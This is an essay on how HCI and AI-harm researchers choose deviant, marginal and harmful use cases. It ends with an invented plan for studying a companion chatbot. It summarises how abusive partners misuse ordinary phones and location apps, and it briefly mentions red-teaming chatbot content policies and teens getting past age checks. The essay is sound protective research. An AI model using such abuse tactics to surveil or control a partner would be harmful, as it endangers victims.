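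A platform may adopt a rule for reasons that have little to do with morals, such as American law on sex trafficking or the demands of payment companies. Those reasons might justify the rule, but they do not make a Swiss escort's advertisement deviant in Switzerland. Researchers who call a use "deviant" should at least say whose rule it breaks.

The dispute can also be about what protects people. Strohmayer, Clamen and Laing (2019), in *Technologies for Social Justice*, worked with Stella, a Montréal organisation run by sex workers. Canada made buying sex a crime in 2014 and says that criminal law protects sex workers, whereas Stella argues that protecting them requires repealing those laws. Many workers cannot safely report a violent client to the police, but they can report him to Stella. Its staff remove anything that would identify the worker and add his description to the Bad Client and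 Aggressor List in a monthly bulletin. Strohmayer, Laing and Comber (2017), in *Technologies and Social Justice Outcomes in Sex Work Charities*, considered how technology supports such charities.

Strohmayer, Clamen and Laing take three questions from the philosopher Nancy Fraser: what justice looks like, how to move towards it, and who decides the answers to the first two. The third matters most when choosing cases. A team that relied on criminal law for the answers might study how people use technology to sell sex illegally, while a team that asked Stella would study how workers warn each other about dangerous men, possibly using the same messages.

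Becker's labelling theory helps researchers decide whether "deviant" is a fair description of a use, but not whether the use is harmful. A woman whose husband follows her to a shelter is in danger whatever anyone calls his behaviour. Researchers still need evidence of injury to decide how urgent a case is.

### What unusual uses can reveal

One reason to study unusual uses is that they show which user designers had in mind. Bardzell's "marginal" user serves this purpose. In *The User Reconfigured*, Bardzell and Bardzell rethink what HCI means by "the user" through sexuality, which they call a relatively marginal use of computing. Considering a woman whose husband bought her phone will make people wonder whether the owner of an account is the person who uses the phone, a question they won't ask if they consider only an office worker who finds a login screen convenient.

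Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum (2018), in *Steampunk, Survivalism and Sex Toys*, call the study of niche or marginalised communities "peripheral practices research". They say it brings more perspectives into HCI, suggests new approaches to existing problems, and makes the field's own assumptions look strange enough to notice. These all benefit HCI, but not necessarily the communities studied.

Unusual cases can also reveal harms that are hard to see in averages. Suppose a location app has a million account holders, who give it 4.5 stars on average, and 2,000 of them use it to control a partner. If all 2,000 partners could add a one-star rating, the average would fall only to 4.49. The people controlling them might give the app five stars, and the company would probably never ask the partners, because they are not the account holders.

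### Designing for a drug dealer and the Pope

Unusual users can also lead designers to products they would not otherwise have considered. In *Interaction Relabelling and extreme characters*, Djajadiningrat, Gaver and Frens (2000) proposed designing for fictional people with exaggerated emotional attitudes. They were reacting against characters like Jack, a stock figure in design scenarios who wears Hugo Boss suits, drives a BMW and looks forward to every appointment. Jack is never tired or bored and has no bad traits. An electronic diary designed for Jack would suit only the feelings that people are happy to admit to.

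They replaced Jack with three other diary owners. The first was a drug dealer who hides his illegal business behind legal activities and cares about his rank. The second was a Pope who finds his formal appointments tedious and would rather walk in the Vatican gardens with his favourite nun. The third was a twenty-year-old schoolteacher with several boyfriends who must not meet each other. The resulting designs were a set of rings for the dealer, a "stubborn pen" for the Pope and a fan for the teacher.

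Djajadiningrat and colleagues imagine a drug dealer using a diary because, they argue, extreme characters expose traits that are common but "remain hidden because they are antisocial" or do not suit a person's status. Many people with ordinary jobs want to conceal an appointment or get out of one, but few would say so in an interview with a designer.

The method has weaknesses, and this example shows some of them. Frens found the Pope too remote to identify with and developed the teacher's fan instead, so the method may not take designers very far from their own experience. The designers thought the ideas for the teacher were the least stereotypical, but a design student called the choice of this character ironically stereotypical in the notes *My Main Takeaway*. A reader of Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, a newsletter that recommended the method, asked how a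 drug dealer differs from an investment banker, and if both would want the same diary, making the character a criminal does not affect the design.

A fictional dealer also cannot tell the designer that she has misunderstood him. This matters little for a playful diary, but it would be a serious problem in work on real crime or real people's sexual lives.

### Intimate partner abuse

Research on abusive partners also studies antisocial behaviour, but gets its evidence from people who have experienced it. Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) based *A Stalker's Paradise* on evidence from 39 women in New York who had survived abuse and 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. The researchers identified 27 types of attack, most of which needed no special skill. Some abusers owned the victim's phone or paid for the family plan, while others guessed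 or demanded a password.

The researchers heard 47 accounts of abusers using location services, including apps for finding a lost phone. They call such products "dual-use" because people can easily use a legitimate tool to spy. Fifteen participants suspected spyware, but only three cases had been confirmed. This is probably an undercount, since none of the participants had used software to look for it. Still, a designer who focused on spyware would miss much of what these women described.

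Freed and colleagues call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary", someone who has logged in, often with the right password, and does only what the ordinary user interface allows. Passwords don't stop such a person. The researchers suggest that designers hold safety reviews, in which someone examines each new feature from an abuser's point of view and notes how it could hurt a partner. They give the example of an app whose welcome page lists the user's recent locations. The list might be of little use to most people but very useful to a jealous husband, so the company could remove it with little loss to most users.

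The right design can depend on a victim's situation. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer et al., 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape, and life apart. The alert "someone is sharing your location" could help a woman who has left her abuser, but it could endanger a woman who still lives with him if he sees it first. Removing spyware is also risky, because an abuser who loses access may become more violent.

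These studies give strong evidence of what abusers do with ordinary products, but little evidence on remedies. Freed and colleagues did not test the safety reviews. All the survivors in their study were women, and almost all had left their abusers. People still living with an abuser might have described other problems.

### Sexuality and sex work

Sexuality became an HCI topic partly through similar arguments about whom designers ignore. In 2011, Gopinaath Kannabiran and co-authors analysed how 70 existing works discussed it, according to *More Than Teledildonics and Porn* (Vitt, 2021). Vitt was announcing a talk in which Kannabiran looked back on the decade since. *A Critical Review of Sexuality, Technology and Disability* notes that HCI has paid little systematic attention to disabled people's sexual lives. A designer who thinks of disabled people only as patients is unlikely to check whether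 a sex-advice chatbot works with a screen reader.

Sex workers have expertise that other people could use, because they have to judge strangers, keep a working identity apart from a private one, and get paid by people who may prefer to stay anonymous. *What can tech learn from sex workers?* (Berkman Klein Center, 2020) introduces a post in which Zahra Stardust and colleagues argue that seeing technology from sex workers' position raises questions about privacy, surveillance and violence for everyone, and so involves more than including more sex workers in design. Someone who sells furniture online and does not want buyers to know her home address has a milder version of the same problem.

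### How security testers choose

Security specialists also study people who misuse systems, but they usually start from the attacker. They write a threat model, which lists what they want to protect, who might attack it and what those attackers can do. They then test the attacks that seem most damaging or most likely.

What security researchers find depends on which attacker they consider. Wilson (2021), in *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Abuse*, remarks that most security classes cover hackers who steal credit card details but rarely mention that one of the first things a family shelter asks a new arrival to do is turn off her phone. Rosanna Bellini, who studies programmes for abusive partners, makes a similar point about tools against phishing and fraud, whose designers mostly had in mind attackers who want money and so may overlook a partner who wants control. Such a partner may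 spend months on one victim for no financial gain.

Researchers who start from the people affected can also miss harms, because they learn only about those that somebody has already suffered and is willing to describe. If a product is new, there may be no such person yet, but a security tester who imagines an attacker could find the fault before anyone gets hurt. Freed and colleagues propose safety reviews that combine the two approaches. The reviewer takes the abuser's point of view, as a security tester would, but draws the scenarios from survivors' experience.

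Security testing is also poorly suited to uses that break a rule but hurt nobody. A tester whose job is to protect a chatbot's content policy will count a consensual erotic story as a successful attack, and the developers will then try to prevent it. ONeill (2025) takes a more favourable view of rule-breaking in *F*ck Around and Find Out*, and proposes treating some misuse of chatbots as a way for beginners to learn how the systems work.

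### Curiosity, damage and distress

Researchers who look for unusual people may treat them as curiosities. Kannabiran says people who hear about his work often ask whether it is about pornography or remote-controlled sex toys. Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum define peripheral practices research partly by its lessons for HCI beyond the community studied, so a project could succeed by their definition without benefiting that community.

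Studying the ordinary side of a stigmatised activity helps. Barwulor and colleagues asked sex workers how they find clients, check them, keep in touch with them and get paid. Apart from checking that clients are safe, these are tasks that other self-employed workers also do. Sharing control of the research also helps. Stella's staff helped set the research questions, choose the methods, analyse the results and write the paper, and they received a separate report for the organisation.

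Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar of Indigenous studies, made a deeper objection in her 2009 open letter *Suspending Damage* to "damage-centred" research, which records a community's pain so that somebody in power will put it right. The researchers mean well, but the help often does not come, and both outsiders and the community itself may start to think of its people as broken. Tuck asked communities to halt such research and proposed studying desire, by which she meant people's hopes, knowledge and contradictions alongside their losses.

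Research on bias is especially open to this criticism because it usually produces a list of harms. *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* found that HCI research about LGBTQ+ people tends to focus on experiences of being stigmatised, politicised, outside the norm or highly vulnerable. A team that follows Tuck's advice might still count how often a chatbot misgenders people, but it would also ask what those people enjoy writing with it. The queer artists who tested GPT-4 wanted to make gloomy or erotic work, and a study that asked only what had offended them could have missed this.

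Despite Tuck's objection, it seems reasonable to record damage when the people concerned want it on record and someone specific could act on it. Many of the people Freed and colleagues spoke to wanted their stories heard because they hoped researchers would work on the problem. This is close to the theory of change that Tuck distrusts, but the survivors chose it themselves, and the study led to specific suggestions for companies.

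Taking part can also cause distress or danger. Freed and colleagues did not ask survivors to sign consent forms, to avoid recording names or other identifying information. They warned that someone at home might find the information sheet, and they had a case worker available throughout. Barwulor and colleagues paid a sex worker to check their questions, used encrypted calls and explained how to set up an anonymous email address. An officer of one sex workers' organisation took part herself to check that the study was safe before telling the members about it.

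These precautions protect participants more than staff. Someone who codes a thousand pages of interviews about violence may suffer from the work, especially if she has been through something similar. Project leaders can divide the worst material among the team, let people decline a case without giving a reason, and budget for counselling. A junior researcher whose contract depends on the project may find it hard to decline, so leaders should offer her that choice before assigning her any material.

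### Recipes for harm and rare cases

A detailed account of abuse might teach people how to abuse. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that security researchers need to know about such abuse because it is already extremely common. They also described only attacks that came up often. This is a good defence of reporting what many abusers already do, but it would not justify publishing a new method that a researcher had thought of, since abusers might learn it before companies could respond. The researcher can instead tell the company first, then publish which feature is dangerous and what would fix it, without giving the steps of the attack.

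Designers also object, sometimes rightly, that some cases are too rare to guide a product. A developer of medical devices commented on the Human Factors International newsletter that her team already observed more diversity among its users than it wanted. She was trying to find what its users had in common, and imagining a drug dealer as a user would not have helped her do that.

Teams can easily mistake a case they have not seen for a rare one. Suppose researchers interview 100 randomly chosen users and none reports a problem. If 3% of all users had the problem, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The interviews therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly 3%, which would be nearly 30,000 people on a service with a million users. Victims of abuse may also not mention it in an interview, so a lack of reports is even weaker evidence that abuse is rare. Freed and colleagues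 cite estimates that one in three women and one in six men experience intimate partner violence during their lives.

Even a truly rare case can deserve attention if the harm is severe or easy to fix. Removing a list of locations from a welcome page takes little work, for example, but redesigning a whole product around one unusual person would need a much stronger reason.

### Refusing to study or build

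Researchers can refuse to do a study when one of these objections has no good reply. They have good reason to refuse if the affected people say no, if the study would have to cause the harm it measures, or if the results would mainly help someone punish the participants. For example, a map of how undocumented migrants use translation apps could be more useful to the police than to any designer. Researchers may also know enough already. If ten studies have shown that a detector flags a dialect, an eleventh set of painful interviews may add little.

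A team can study a use case and still refuse to build for it. For example, it might study how abusers use location apps and then decline to help with a "safer" app for monitoring a spouse, because a better design would make monitoring look respectable. Stella's staff discussed digital versions of their list with the researchers, but an organisation in their position could reasonably decide that paper is safer than a database the police might seize.

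Refusing to study a use case has risks. A less careful team may do the work instead, and a company may treat the lack of studies as evidence that there are no problems. Researchers can do little about the first risk, but they can reduce the second by publishing what they declined to study and why.

### A constructed example: choosing cases for a companion chatbot

The following example is invented, although some details come from real studies. Five researchers have nine months to study bias and harm in a companion chatbot for adults. The chatbot stores what users tell it, plays characters they create, and has about a million users. The team can study at most four cases.

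To list possible cases, the researchers talk to the company's support staff, read public forums, and hold focus groups with several community organisations. They end up with eight cases. Haxvig (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Model Interfaces Through Critical and Participatory Design*, proposed a similar start for a study of ChatGPT. Feminist and queer activists would supply the real situations behind the test prompts and later help interpret the answers.

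The researchers first drop any case that the affected people do not want studied, or that cannot be studied without causing the harm. They rank the rest by how serious the harm could be, whether ordinary tests would miss it, and whether the company could do anything about it. They do not add up scores, because a high score for seriousness could then outweigh a refusal by the people concerned. They also want contrasting cases, as Strengers and colleagues did when choosing their scenarios.

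The team excludes several cases. Some users play villains, which goes against the designers' expectations, but nobody has complained. One man talks to his companion in Latin, and its mistakes amuse him. Some widowed users have created copies of their dead spouses, but two bereavement groups say their members do not want researchers to approach them this year, so the team does not study this case.

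The remaining use case is sexual role-play by teenagers who have got past the age check. It could be very harmful and is probably not rare, since Kieserman and colleagues cite a survey which estimates that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion by the spring of 2025. But to test the chatbot, the researchers would have to produce sexual text about children, and to interview users, they would have to find the children. They refuse to study it, publish their reasons, and refer the question to a child-protection organisation with the legal authority and training to pursue it.

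The team keeps these four:

| Case | Reason | People consulted | Safeguards | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults write erotic stories (deviant) | Filters may block consensual scenes and allow coercive ones | Adult users, including queer and disabled adults; moderators of fan fiction sites | Participants describe blocked scenes but keep their own logs; staff may decline the case | After 20 participants, or at once if the company asks for their names |
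| A user writes in African American English (marginal) | The companion may misread her, correct her or imitate her | Speakers from several regions; a linguist who speaks the dialect | Pay for every session; a written promise not to train on the messages; participants approve quotations | After 300 pairs of messages, whatever the results, or at once if the company breaks its promise |
| A partner with the password reads what the companion remembers (harmful) | Users confide things that a partner could use to control them | Domestic violence advocates first, then survivors whom the advocates think it safe to contact | Tests only on invented accounts; no signed forms; a case worker at interviews; a private report to the company before publication | After a review of every screen for all three phases of abuse, or at once if an advocate sees a danger |
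| A user feels unable to stop (harmful to the user) | Usage figures would count her as a success | Adults who have already cut down; a clinician | No experiment that encourages use; referral for anyone in crisis; no quotations from small forums | After 25 interviews, or sooner if five in a row add nothing new; an interview ends if the participant is distressed |

Some of the stopping rules protect people, and these take effect immediately. The others prevent the team from collecting material until it gets the answer it expected. For instance, the dialect test ends at 300 pairs even if the difference is just short of statistical significance. The review of partners' access also ends after a fixed number of checks. An app with 40 screens needs 120, one per screen in each of the three phases.

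The forum safeguard follows Kieserman and colleagues, who found a small Reddit community of people who considered themselves addicted to Character.AI. A reader could have identified individual members, so the researchers combined the community's posts with similar ones from larger forums. The team in the invented study goes further and does not quote the small forum at all, because anyone could find a post's author by searching for the quoted words.

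The cases conflict. The erotic writers want the companion to remember more, because it keeps forgetting the plot, while the advocates want it to remember less, or to let users erase things quickly, because a partner with the password can read everything. One possible compromise is a hidden compartment with a second password, though Freed and colleagues warn that abusers might find such tools suspicious and that someone under threat could struggle to use them.

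The team instead suggests that the companion forget each conversation when it ends unless the user saves it, and asks the advocates to review how that option is worded. The writers would have to save their stories, which is a nuisance. If the team had studied only the writers, it would probably have recommended a longer memory for everyone.
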